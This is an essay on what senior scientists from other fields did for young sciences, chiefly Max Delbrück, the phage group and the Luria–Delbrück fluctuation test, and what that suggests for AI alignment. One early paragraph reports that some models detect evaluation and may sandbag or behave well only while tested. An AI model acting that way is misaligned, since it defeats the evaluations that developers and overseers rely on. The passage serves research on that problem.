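# What senior researchers from other fields have done for young sciences, and what it implies for AI alignment

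## Why the question arises, and how to judge a newcomer's effect on a field

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. The field has few agreed problems and methods, and several organizations want to bring in theorists from other fields, people who work mainly by proof, mathematical model or formal argument. Many of those they have in mind are already well known in mathematics, physics, economics or computer science. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians have entered unfamiliar sciences before, sometimes with great effect, and what they did is evidence about whether the plan is a good one.

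The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a grant program called the Alignment Project. The institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and led to 60 grants, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), the institute's Geoffrey Irving said a core aim of the program was to get more experts in theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so. One of the areas he named was complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), Lionel Levine invites mathematicians to work on open problems that require no background in AI safety.

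In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, the institute uses entropy as an analogy for what it hopes theory can do. Entropy gave engineers a measure of the average information in a stream of messages, and therefore a limit on how far any method could compress them. The institute suspects that AI security has similar intuitive concepts, and that expressing them mathematically would make intractable problems approachable.

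### What makes alignment a young science

A young science is a field without settled problems, methods or standards for judging results. Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the framework that scientists in a mature field share. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, explains the word as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

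*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reports a high level of expert agreement on research priorities. But a priority is usually a topic, and experts can agree that a topic matters while disagreeing about what an answer would look like.

One unsettled question among the priorities is how much a model's good behavior in tests should raise confidence about its behavior outside them. Developers test a model before they release it, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Such a model may understate its harmful capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during the test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why the question is hard to answer with the usual methods. Researchers can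 make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating, but they cannot check whether a model is aligned by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much each one reveals.

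Combining the proxies is also difficult. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they all rest on one mistaken assumption and fail together, the chance is still 20%. Researchers have no agreed way to estimate where a real set of tests falls between those two figures, so a probability theorist might reasonably think there was work to do here.

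Standards of evidence in alignment are also unsettled. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. The sample is very small and was coded by one person, and the measure is harsh because a replication normally appears after the paper it replicates. Still, alignment researchers have no generally accepted equivalent of the written rules for how much evidence is enough to certify an aircraft.

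### Problem choice, rigor and research taste

Newcomers can change a field in several ways, and three of them need separate names.

Problem choice means deciding which questions, and which experimental or formal systems, a field works on. For example, a geneticist who chooses to study inheritance in fruit flies instead of cattle will see many more generations in a career. Levine gives the mathematician's version: "of all the theorems we might prove, which ones deserve the effort?"

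Rigor is the standard an argument, measurement or proof must meet before a field accepts it. Medical researchers apply such a standard when they refuse to accept that a drug works until patients taking it have done better than a control group. Navaie's examples include the rules that others must be able to replicate a finding and that researchers must register a hypothesis before testing it.

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and approaches will prove fruitful. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, defines it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. When Wilhelm Röntgen noticed an unexpected glow on a screen across his laboratory in 1895, he had to decide whether it deserved weeks of work or a quick check of the equipment. He pursued it and found X-rays. Taste takes a long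 time to acquire because researchers often learn only years later whether a choice was good. A senior theorist who changes fields brings a taste formed by the old field's successes and failures, and it may not suit the new one.

A scientist can work rigorously on the wrong question. The American chemist Theodore William Richards spent much of a career measuring atomic weights, the masses of atoms of different elements relative to one another. According to *Theodore W. Richards*, these numbers seemed to Richards "the most definite and unchanging of all the properties of material". Herschbach's *Theodore William Richards* describes how Richards redetermined the weights of about 25 elements, checked every operation with parallel experiments, and won the 1914 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an accuracy nobody had reached before. Then physicists found that most elements are mixtures of isotopes,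 atoms of the same element with different masses. The atomic weight of such an element is an average over the mixture, which makes it less fundamental than Richards had supposed. The weighing was sound, so more careful weighing would not have exposed the mistaken belief that each number described a single kind of atom.

Richards's rigor was needed to test an idea that came from outside his laboratory. By 1913 the young chemist Kasimir Fajans had helped to propose the theory of isotopes, and his pupil Max Lembert went to Richards's laboratory to find out whether lead from radioactive minerals weighed the same as ordinary lead. The two differed by about a whole unit of mass, which was compelling evidence for isotopes.

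Richards's taste was weaker. Herschbach recounts that Richards clung for years to a theory of compressible atoms and dismissed as "twaddle" his former student Gilbert Lewis's idea that pairs of electrons hold atoms together. Chemistry students now learn Lewis's idea in their first year.

Levine gives a software example of the same gap. A company wants its recommendation system to benefit users, leaves "benefit" undefined, and measures the time people spend on the platform. However exactly it measures that time, content that makes people angry or addicted will still score well.

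### Migrants, visitors, collaborators and funders

A migrant is a researcher who, after training or a career in one field, does sustained but not necessarily permanent work in another. For example, Smith notes in *Origins of molecular neurobiology* that several physicists who had helped start molecular biology came to think two decades later that its major problems were solved, and moved on to the nervous system.

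Histories often credit visitors, collaborators and funders alike with "bringing physics into biology", though they did quite different things. A visitor contributes an idea, a lecture or a book, then returns to their own field. A collaborator supplies a skill to people who already work in the field, as Richards did for Fajans. A funder decides which researchers get the money to try. Rheinberger's *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes how Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation paid physicists, chemists and mathematicians who were willing to take up biological questions.

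The distinction applies to alignment now. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold chairs in economics at Yale and MIT, are among the Alignment Project's grant recipients and will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. A grant alone doesn't make either of them a migrant, but the word will fit if they are still working on alignment in five or ten years.

A field may also need conversation with outsiders more than it needs outsiders to move into it. Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, argue that new hypotheses often come from long exchanges between insiders, who know a field well enough to notice when something is wrong, and outsiders, who know patterns from elsewhere that could explain it. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays shows why the insider's knowledge matters. Anyone could have seen the screen glow, but only someone who knew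 that magnets deflect cathode rays, the streams of particles physicists were then studying, could tell that something else was causing it. A newcomer lacks that knowledge at first, and may miss the anomaly or spend a year on something every insider can explain. Duede and Evans add that an insider in one field can be a useful outsider in another. On their account, a physicist who stays in physics and talks to biologists for ten years may contribute as much as one who moves.

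Researchers count as senior if they had an independent research record before changing fields, and as early-career migrants if they did not. Many of the most celebrated migrants were young when they moved. Max Delbrück, the physicist who became a founder of molecular biology, was about thirty. Abraham Wald, born in 1902, began as a pure mathematician in Vienna and turned to statistics in the mid-1930s. He was young but already a working mathematician, so age and standing have to be recorded separately. A person of thirty can spend several years learning a new subject and has little reputation to protect. A professor of fifty-five has students, money and the attention of colleagues, but also habits that have worked for decades. The success of people who moved at thirty is therefore weak evidence of how the established researchers whom people in alignment hope to attract would do. One such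 researcher, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, has moved to OpenAI.

### Two traps in arguing from history

The standard story about survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from its survivors alone, also features Wald. During the Second World War he studied the vulnerability of American aircraft, using records of damage to the planes that came back. Those records contained no fatal hits, because planes with fatal hits did not return. In the popular version, the military wanted to armor the parts with the most holes, and Wald told them to armor the engines, where returning planes had few. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in Wald's memoranda, although a colleague's later note confirms the reasoning about unseen hits.

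What Wald did was more interesting than the legend. Take 400 planes, of which 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Assume that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. Dividing each group of damaged survivors by its chance of surviving that many hits puts the lost planes back into the count, and the total must equal the 20% of planes that did not come home untouched:

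0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could calculate this because he knew 400 planes had taken off. Historians of science rarely have the equivalent number. They know which physicists transformed biology, but not how many others tried it, achieved nothing and went back to physics or left research.

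Leaving out failures can even reverse the lesson. Suppose 100 newcomers ignore the existing literature of their new field and 100 study it first. Of those who ignore it, 5 become famous and 95 achieve nothing. Of those who study it, 2 become famous and 70 do solid, useful work. Five of the seven famous newcomers ignored the literature, so a reader of their biographies will conclude that ignorance is an advantage. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004) reports a real case of this omission. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, and they said they had not "because we're interested in success".

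People at the time also could not easily tell which efforts would succeed. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, it was not at all clear in the 1930s and 1940s which cross-disciplinary work on the nature of life, if any, would be productive. Studying researchers who changed fields and failed helps, but historians tend to remember the conspicuous failures. Statistics on field changes include less conspicuous cases, but they also miss people who moved and never published.

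The counterfactual problem is that a field may have been about to change anyway. When we credit a newcomer with a change, we claim that without them it would have happened later, in another form, or not at all. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) treats such claims as central to historical explanation. They are hard to check because history happened only once, but some evidence bears on them.

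The best evidence that a field would have made a discovery without a newcomer is that someone else made it independently. Richards's laboratory showed in 1913 and 1914 that lead from different sources had different atomic weights. In 1919 the physicist Francis Aston separated the isotopes of neon with a mass spectrometer, and he went on to measure more than 200 isotopes. If Lembert had never crossed the Atlantic, chemists would probably have accepted isotopes a few years later. The lead measurements still mattered, but mostly because they led chemists to accept isotopes sooner.

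Judging a newcomer's effect also requires accounting for earlier work in the field. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, points to a biophysical tradition that existed before molecular biology emerged in the 1930s, so physics had already influenced biology when physicists arrived then. Newcomers also usually arrive along with other changes. Weaver's money reached biology together with the physicists and their instruments, so a historian who credits the physicists' way of thinking has to explain why other people with the same money and instruments would not have achieved as much.

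### What to ask of each case

These difficulties do not make history useless, but they do mean asking the same things of a failure as of a success.

- Who moved, at what age and with what standing, and did they stay? The answer separates migrants from visitors and shows whether a case says anything about senior people.
- What did they change: the choice of problems, the standard of rigor, or research taste? Would insiders have made the same change soon afterwards?
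- What did they miss or get wrong, and how did anyone find out? Bowkis and colleagues recall that most physicists of the nineteenth century believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. A newcomer's mistake in physics or biology could meet the same fate. In alignment, the decisive observation might be an accident with a deployed system.
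- What made the move work or fail? Candidates include a good experimental system, partners who knew the field, patient money, and a newcomer's willingness to learn what the insiders already knew.

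## Max Delbrück and the phage group

Max Delbrück (1906–1981) was a German theoretical physicist who, in his thirties, began to study bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. He led a loose circle of researchers, known as the phage group, that helped found molecular biology, the study of how molecules carry out living processes. In 1969 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with two other members, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. Few scientists who changed fields have had more influence, and Delbrück and his friends also left candid accounts of their mistakes.

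### From quantum physics to viruses

Delbrück took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1930 with a thesis on the bond between two lithium atoms. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces his interest in biology to 1931, when he worked in Copenhagen with the physicist Niels Bohr. Physicists could describe light as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr called such descriptions complementary and wondered whether biology had something similar. Perhaps one could find out where all of an animal's molecules were or watch how it behaved, but never both. Delbrück found this "intriguing and annoying at the same time", because Bohr did not know much biology, and decided to learn some himself.

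In 1932 Delbrück became assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin, partly because her institute was close to one for biology. He started a private discussion group of physicists and biologists, where he met the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation researcher Karl Zimmer. Zimmer recalled that they met two or three times a week and talked for ten hours or more. In 1935 the three published a paper on mutation. Delbrück supplied the theory, in which a gene is an unusually stable molecule and only a large dose of energy, such as from radiation, can rearrange its atoms. The paper appeared in an obscure journal and got what Delbrück called "a funeral first class". Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* made it famous a decade later.

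Delbrück was 31 when he left for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. He had already published independent research, including a prediction about the scattering of gamma rays that still bears his name, but in age and position he was closer to a modern postdoc than to a senior researcher. He had never held a professorship, and Nazi officials had blocked him from a university career by judging him politically immature, so he gave up less than a settled physicist would have. He had also been doing biology part-time for about five years.

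Delbrück had gone to Caltech to learn fruit fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, but he failed. In an interview with Harding (1979), *Max Delbrück*, he remembered despairing over the group's papers because "every genotype was about a mile long". Then he missed a seminar on phage because he was camping, and asked the speaker, Emory Ellis, what it had been about.

Ellis was a physical chemist with money for cancer research. He thought viruses might play a part in cancer, and that bacterial viruses might be the best to start with. He had taught himself to grow bacteria, borrowed *E. coli*, then an obscure species, from a friend, and isolated a phage from a liter of Los Angeles sewage. He showed Delbrück glass plates covered with an even film of bacteria. Wherever one phage had landed, it and its descendants had killed the bacteria and left a clear hole about a millimeter wide, called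 a plaque. Anyone could hold a plate up to the light and count the viruses. Delbrück had not dreamed of being able to do "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and he asked Ellis whether he could join him.

### Why phage suited a physicist

Phages multiply fast. Infected bacteria begin to burst after about 20 minutes, and each releases a hundred or more new phages, so a researcher can plan an experiment in the morning and count the plates the next day. Phages are also simple, consisting of little more than protein and nucleic acid in roughly equal parts. A physicist could study how they reproduced without first learning animal anatomy or the vocabulary of the fly geneticists. Delbrück wanted to understand reproduction above all, because he thought physics might be unable to explain it.

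Ellis and Delbrück published their methods in 1939. In the one-step growth experiment, they infected bacteria at one moment and counted plaques at intervals. The count stayed level for the latent period and then rose steeply as the cells burst. Dividing the final count by the first gives the average number of phages one bacterium releases.

An average can hide differences between individual bacteria, so they also studied bacteria one at a time. They diluted the infected culture until most samples contained no infected bacteria. An experimenter can calculate how much to dilute the culture using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events. If the samples contain 0.2 infected bacteria on average, 82% will have none, 16% will have one and fewer than 2% will have more. About nine in ten of the samples that produce any phages therefore contain phages from a single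 bacterium. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who later joined the group, recalled Delbrück's early papers as a "little green island of logic" in a literature full of speculation and pointless quarrels.

Others had recognized that phage was a good choice before Delbrück did. The geneticist Hermann Muller proposed it as a simple model of the gene in 1922. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger then did what Hayes calls the foundational work of modern phage research, and Burnet anticipated the single-cell experiment. But Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields soon afterwards, and neither left students to continue the work.

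Ellis had to give up phage after a year, when his sponsor decided that bacterial viruses were too far from cancer and sent him back to tumors in mice. Delbrück's sponsor, the Rockefeller Foundation, was more patient. It renewed his fellowship, and when he took a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 1940, it paid half of his $2,500 salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. Ellis had started working on phage before Delbrück, and he might well have continued if he had had a funder like that.

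Salvador Luria was already moving toward phage research, as Cristy Gelling recounts in Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies*. A young Italian doctor bored with medicine, he was training in radiology in Rome and learning some physics in Enrico Fermi's group when he read the 1935 paper on the gene. Later, on a stalled trolley car, he got talking to a microbiologist who was using phages to measure the bacteria in the Tiber, and he realized that phage might be the way to test Delbrück's ideas. He fled Paris by bicycle in 1940 as the German army approached, reached New York, and met Delbrück that December. Biologists would probably have taken up phage genetics without Delbrück's visit to Ellis, but Luria might not have looked for a test without reading Delbrück's theory.

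The third founder was Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis whom Delbrück invited to Nashville in early 1943. Delbrück described the trio as two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

Most phage researchers at the time worked on viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory found a latent period of 20 minutes and another found 35, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the two had studied different viruses. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded the main researchers to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, and to grow them all on one strain of *E. coli*, strain B. They called this agreement the phage treaty. From then on, laboratories could check each other's numbers and build on them.

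The treaty also narrowed the field. All seven phages kill the cells in which they multiply. Other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium and pass to its descendants, a condition called lysogeny. Nobody could discover this by studying only T1 to T7. André Lwoff took up lysogeny in Paris around 1949.

*Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* about the Nobel Prize, describes Delbrück and Luria's early work as a fresh start that set aside 25 years of other people's results. Those results came from dozens of unmatched strains, which made them unusually hard to use. Newcomers to other fields rarely have such a good reason to skip the existing research.

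### The fluctuation test

When phage attacks a dense culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid turns clear within hours. A little later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied, and their descendants are also resistant. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) compared two hypotheses about where the survivors come from.

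- **Acquired immunity.** Every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack. One that does survive becomes resistant and passes its resistance on. No bacterium is resistant until the phage arrives.
- **Mutation.** Now and then a bacterium becomes resistant by chance while the culture is growing, whether or not there is any phage about. When the phage comes, it kills all the others.

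Many bacteriologists doubted that bacteria had genes, and thought that bacteria inherited traits acquired from contact with their surroundings. If resistance to viruses arose by mutation, bacteria were much more like other organisms than these bacteriologists supposed.

Inspecting the bacteria could not show which hypothesis was right, because the only test for resistance was to expose them to phage, and a survivor's offspring would be resistant either way. Luria tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as it should if mutations accumulate, but his counts varied so much from day to day that they seemed worthless.

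In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, Luria was teasing a colleague who kept losing dimes to a slot machine when the colleague hit the jackpot. Luria wrote in his autobiography that this started him thinking about how slot machines pay out, and he saw that the large variation in his counts might answer his question.

Suppose an experimenter starts many separate cultures from a few hundred sensitive bacteria each, lets each grow to a few hundred million, and then spreads each one on a plate covered with phage. Under acquired immunity, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, independently of its relatives, so the number of survivors per culture follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of that distribution, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. If the cultures average 16 survivors, the variance should also be about 16, which gives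 a standard deviation of about 4, and nearly all the counts should fall between 8 and 24.

Under mutation, the count depends on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates in the last generation leaves one resistant cell. One that mutated ten generations earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Luria and Delbrück calculated the consequences in continuous time, but the reasoning is easier to follow one generation at a time. Let μ be the chance that a bacterium mutates in a generation, and N the final number of bacteria. Counting back k generations from the end:

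- The culture then held N/2ᵏ bacteria, so the expected number of mutations is μN/2ᵏ.
- Each of those mutants has 2ᵏ resistant descendants by the end. The generation therefore adds (μN/2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ = μN to the mean, which is the same for every generation.
- The number of mutations has a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also μN/2ᵏ. Multiplying a random number by 2ᵏ multiplies its variance by 4ᵏ, so the generation adds (μN/2ᵏ) × 4ᵏ = μN × 2ᵏ to the variance.

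The last generation adds μN to the variance, and the generation ten before it adds 1,024 times as much. Most cultures never have a very early mutation, but a culture that does will be full of resistant bacteria, so the variance should be far above the mean.

Before testing this, Luria had to rule out that his plating method had caused the variation. He took ten samples from a single culture. They had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, and random sampling should make the two about equal. Then he tested separate cultures. In the experiment with the clearest numbers, 87 cultures had a mean of 28.6 and a variance of 6,431, about 225 times the mean. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant bacteria, 17 had exactly one, and a few had more than a hundred. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, the chance of a given culture having none would have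 been less than one in a trillion.

The same 29 cultures gave an estimate of the mutation rate. Nobody could count mutations directly, because a hundred resistant bacteria might come from a hundred mutations or from one early mutant. A culture with no resistant bacteria, however, must have had no mutations. If the cultures have m mutations on average, the Poisson formula gives the proportion with none:

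P₀ = e⁻ᵐ

Here P₀ was 29/87, or one third, so m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 mutations per culture. Luria and Delbrück chose a unit of time that makes the expected number of mutations equal to the mutation rate times the increase in bacteria. Each culture grew to about 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, so the rate is 1.10 / (2.4 × 10⁸), or about 0.46 × 10⁻⁸ per bacterium per unit of time (they printed 0.47). A division takes ln 2, or 0.69, of these units, so the rate is 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ per division, or about one mutation to resistance in every 300 million divisions.

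The theory did not fit perfectly, predicting a standard deviation 1.5 times the mean when this experiment gave 2.8. Estimating the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ per unit of time over ten experiments, roughly five times the first estimate. Luria and Delbrück traced both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, and suggested that fast-growing bacteria might mutate more often than their theory assumed. The choice between the hypotheses did not depend on the exact rate, because acquired immunity could not produce anything like the observed variance. They considered mutation proved "in our case" and left open whether it was the general rule.

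A footnote to the paper divides the credit as "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Luria, the doctor, had the idea of comparing separate cultures and wrote to Delbrück about it. By Hayes's account, Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory two weeks later. Luria had spent time among physicists and was already thinking about probability, so the work doesn't divide neatly into a biologist's idea and a physicist's proof. He could probably have persuaded many biologists with the variance alone. Delbrück turned a contrast between "similar" and "wildly different" into quantities that others could calculate and check, and made the test a way to measure mutation rates.

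Luria and Delbrück thought that, among earlier phage workers, Burnet had come nearest to proving that resistant bacteria exist before they meet the virus. He reported in 1929 that he could pick out some colonies by their appearance before adding any virus, and that these proved resistant.

Mathematics alone was not enough either. Robert Robbins, in a 2001 introduction to Luria and Delbrück's paper, notes that the British physical chemist Cyril Hinshelwood had also applied mathematical models to bacterial inheritance. Hinshelwood claimed they proved that all inherited variation in bacteria came from shifting chemical equilibria, without genes. Luria and Delbrück, by contrast, found a quantity on which the rival hypotheses disagreed by a factor of hundreds, and measured it.

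### The summer course and the group's habits

In 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. He later thought it was Luria who had pushed for the course, arguing that phage would never become an important line of research unless more people worked on it. The laboratory's director, the geneticist Milislav Demerec, hosted the course and switched his own research from fruit flies to bacteria and phages.

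Biologists, biochemists and physicists took the course together. To get in, they had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. Delbrück had seen the need for such a test at Vanderbilt, where he tried to teach phage to undergraduates who could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. Phage workers do that kind of calculation every time they dilute a sample and count its plaques.

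The course ran for 26 summers and taught more than 400 people. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten, at least 30, nearly a quarter, became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though people who chose to attend were presumably already interested in phage. Delbrück put more weight on the others, who could now understand the phage literature. *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* (Maloy, 2024) credits this course and its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world.

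Eight people came to the first phage meeting, in Nashville in 1947, and the annual meetings later drew hundreds. According to Hayes, the recruits up to 1953 came about equally from the physical and biological sciences. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) used the group to study how a new specialty forms. Mullins, a sociologist, later developed a general account of research groups. According to the summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, that account holds that most groups fail, that success depends on having a research program, and that a successful group disperses as its students make their own names. The phage group dispersed in this way. Ole Maaløe took phage research back to Copenhagen, and Élie Wollman took it to Paris. James Watson, who had been Luria's doctoral student, went to Europe in 1950 and was soon working on the structure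 of DNA.

People who passed through the group also picked up a way of judging work. Delbrück said he had copied its main principle, openness, from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. Everyone was to tell everyone else what they were doing and thinking, without worrying about who got the credit. The other half was criticism, and Delbrück's usual response to a new result was "I don't believe a word of it." According to Caltech's magazine, he would take colleagues to a marine laboratory, lock them up with pencils and paper, and order them to write. They criticized one another's drafts, his wife Manny typed, and after three days each had a finished paper.

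Delbrück had seen an audience without such habits. When Ellis gave another seminar at Caltech and passed round plates with plaques on them, everyone murmured in admiration. A few days later Morgan's wife admitted to Delbrück that she hadn't seen any plaques because the light was too poor. He asked around and found that nobody else had seen them either.

Delbrück's skepticism was often sound. When early electron microscope pictures seemed to show phages swimming towards bacteria, he thought it very unlikely that they could swim, and Anderson later showed that the effect was an artifact. But Hayes, who admired him, writes that he was often wrong in his scientific judgment, though always the first to admit it. One visitor to the Caltech seminars of 1949 remembered him insisting that results should fit "some form of pretty hypothesis", which results in biology do not always do.

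### What Delbrück and the group got wrong

Delbrück entered biology hoping to find new laws of nature. He still hoped to in 1949, when he gave the lecture *A Physicist Looks at Biology* to the Connecticut Academy of Arts and Sciences. He described the puzzlement of a physicist who finds no "absolute phenomena" in biology, only organisms that are links in a chain of evolution. He suggested that some features of the living cell, perhaps even replication, might be complementary to atomic physics, so that biologists would need new concepts to describe them.

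Four years later Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Its two strands are complementary, so each can serve as a template for a new partner, and ordinary chemistry is enough to explain the copying. No paradox like wave-particle duality turned up. Delbrück's mistaken hope of finding one did his experiments little direct harm, since none of them depended on it, and it had led him to the excellent problem of replication. But it may have made him underestimate how interesting chemistry was.

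Phage research suffered from the group's neglect of chemistry. The group's best methods counted the phages that went into a culture and the phages that came out, but could not show what happened in the 20 minutes between. In a 1946 lecture Delbrück said that the first aim should be to count the viruses inside a cell at any given moment, and that he and his colleagues had failed to find a way. A. H. Doermann did it between 1949 and 1952 by breaking cells open at intervals. For about the first 12 minutes he found no infectious phages, and after that the number rose in a straight line. If phages multiplied by splitting in two, the number would have risen exponentially, so the linear rise suggested that the cell was assembling them from parts.

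Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York had published strong evidence in 1944 that DNA carries heredity. They worked with pneumococci, bacteria that come in several types with different sugar coats. An extract from one type can enable another type to make the first type's coat, and the descendants inherit the change. Avery's group purified the active substance and found that it was DNA.

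The phage workers must have known about this. Delbrück and Luria had both visited Avery while the work was going on. Avery's brother Roy taught at Vanderbilt, and in 1943 he showed Delbrück a 17-page letter in which Avery described the result. Delbrück remembered reading it in Roy's office and said 35 years later that the discovery had come as "a total shock and surprise", but he and his colleagues did not follow it up.

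Hayes offers several defenses. The phenomenon seemed peculiar to the coats of one species, and bacterial genetics hardly existed. Chemists thought DNA was a "stupid" molecule that repeated the same four units and could not carry complex information. Protein, the favorite candidate for the genetic material, might still have contaminated Avery's samples. These were respectable reasons to doubt that genes consist of DNA, but weaker reasons not to investigate, because phage is about half protein and half nucleic acid, which gave the group an unusually good chance to test one against the other. Hayes thinks the most important reason was that Avery's problem looked like biochemistry. Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably in part without knowing it.

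In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase ran the test on phage. DNA contains phosphorus and no sulfur, while the phage's protein contains sulfur and almost no phosphorus. They labeled the DNA with radioactive phosphorus and the protein with radioactive sulfur, let the phages infect bacteria, and looked for the radioactivity. The DNA had gone into the cells, but most of the protein was still outside, as empty heads. Since the infected cells went on to produce new phages, the DNA seemed to carry the instructions.

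Phage workers who had done nothing with Avery's result accepted Hershey and Chase's, although Hayes calls their experiment the less rigorous of the two. It showed that most of the protein stayed outside the cell, but a little may have got in. Other evidence had accumulated in the eight years between the two experiments, so Hershey and Chase's result was not the only reason for the change of mind. Still, the members of the group prided themselves on strict standards of proof, yet they found evidence much easier to believe when it came from one of their own, working with their own virus.

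Delbrück made another mistake about DNA, but this time his habits served the field better. He doubted that the two intertwined strands could unwind and separate as Watson and Crick proposed. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck (1906–1981)*, an encyclopedia biography, describes the alternative he published in 1954, in which the strands break into short pieces as they copy themselves. He also suggested ways to test how DNA copies itself, and his work helped others see what experiment was needed. In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria with a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to the ordinary form, and weighed the DNA of later generations. They found that each new molecule has one old strand and one new one, as Watson and Crick had said.

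### Established physicists in the phage world

Delbrück and Luria were young when they took up phage, but some of the physicists who followed them were not. Leo Szilard, who had worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, took the summer course in 1947 at the age of 49. He set up a laboratory with the chemist Aaron Novick, and they built a chemostat, a vessel that keeps bacteria growing at a constant rate indefinitely. Researchers used chemostats to do an experiment that Luria had tried without success, and confirmed that the proportion of mutants rises with time. The biologist Jacques Monod independently invented much the same device, so biologists would have had it soon even without Szilard and Novick.

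Jean Weigle was head of the physics institute at the University of Geneva when he visited Caltech in the late 1940s. He began spending winters there working on phage, then resigned his professorship to do it full time. His reports persuaded Edward Kellenberger, an electron microscopist in Geneva, to study phages with his microscope. Szilard and Weigle were already senior when they moved into phage research, and both did useful work after learning the methods from people who already knew them.

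Richard Feynman, who was more famous than either, spent a sabbatical in the Caltech phage laboratory around 1960, in his early forties, mapping mutations by crossing phages and counting plaques. He found that a second mutation in a gene could sometimes undo the effect of the first. The result was real, but he got it through ordinary bench work, and the mathematical methods that had worked so well for him in physics helped little. He worked unusually hard for a visitor, then went back to physics.

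Delbrück himself changed fields a second time, now as a senior scientist. By the early 1950s he was a professor at Caltech in his mid-forties, with students, money and a great reputation. He thought phage research was in good hands, so he turned to the senses. As he had with phage, he wanted a simple organism, this time one that could show how a living thing turns a signal from outside into a response. He settled on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks bend towards light. He gathered another group around it and ran eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, which drew more than a hundred people. They never discovered exactly how the fungus does it, though Delbrück had the same taste for simple systems and far more resources than he had at 31. One likely reason he had less success is that the fungus's response to light, unlike heredity, had no simple molecular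 explanation.

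## Physicists and chemists in the wider rise of molecular biology

The phage group was one of several groups that created molecular biology. While its members counted plaques, physicists and chemists in Leeds, Cambridge, London and Pasadena were working out the shapes of the molecules in living cells. The outsiders who entered biology between about 1930 and 1960 brought instruments, money, prestige and theory, though few brought more than one.

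### Instruments: the crystallographers

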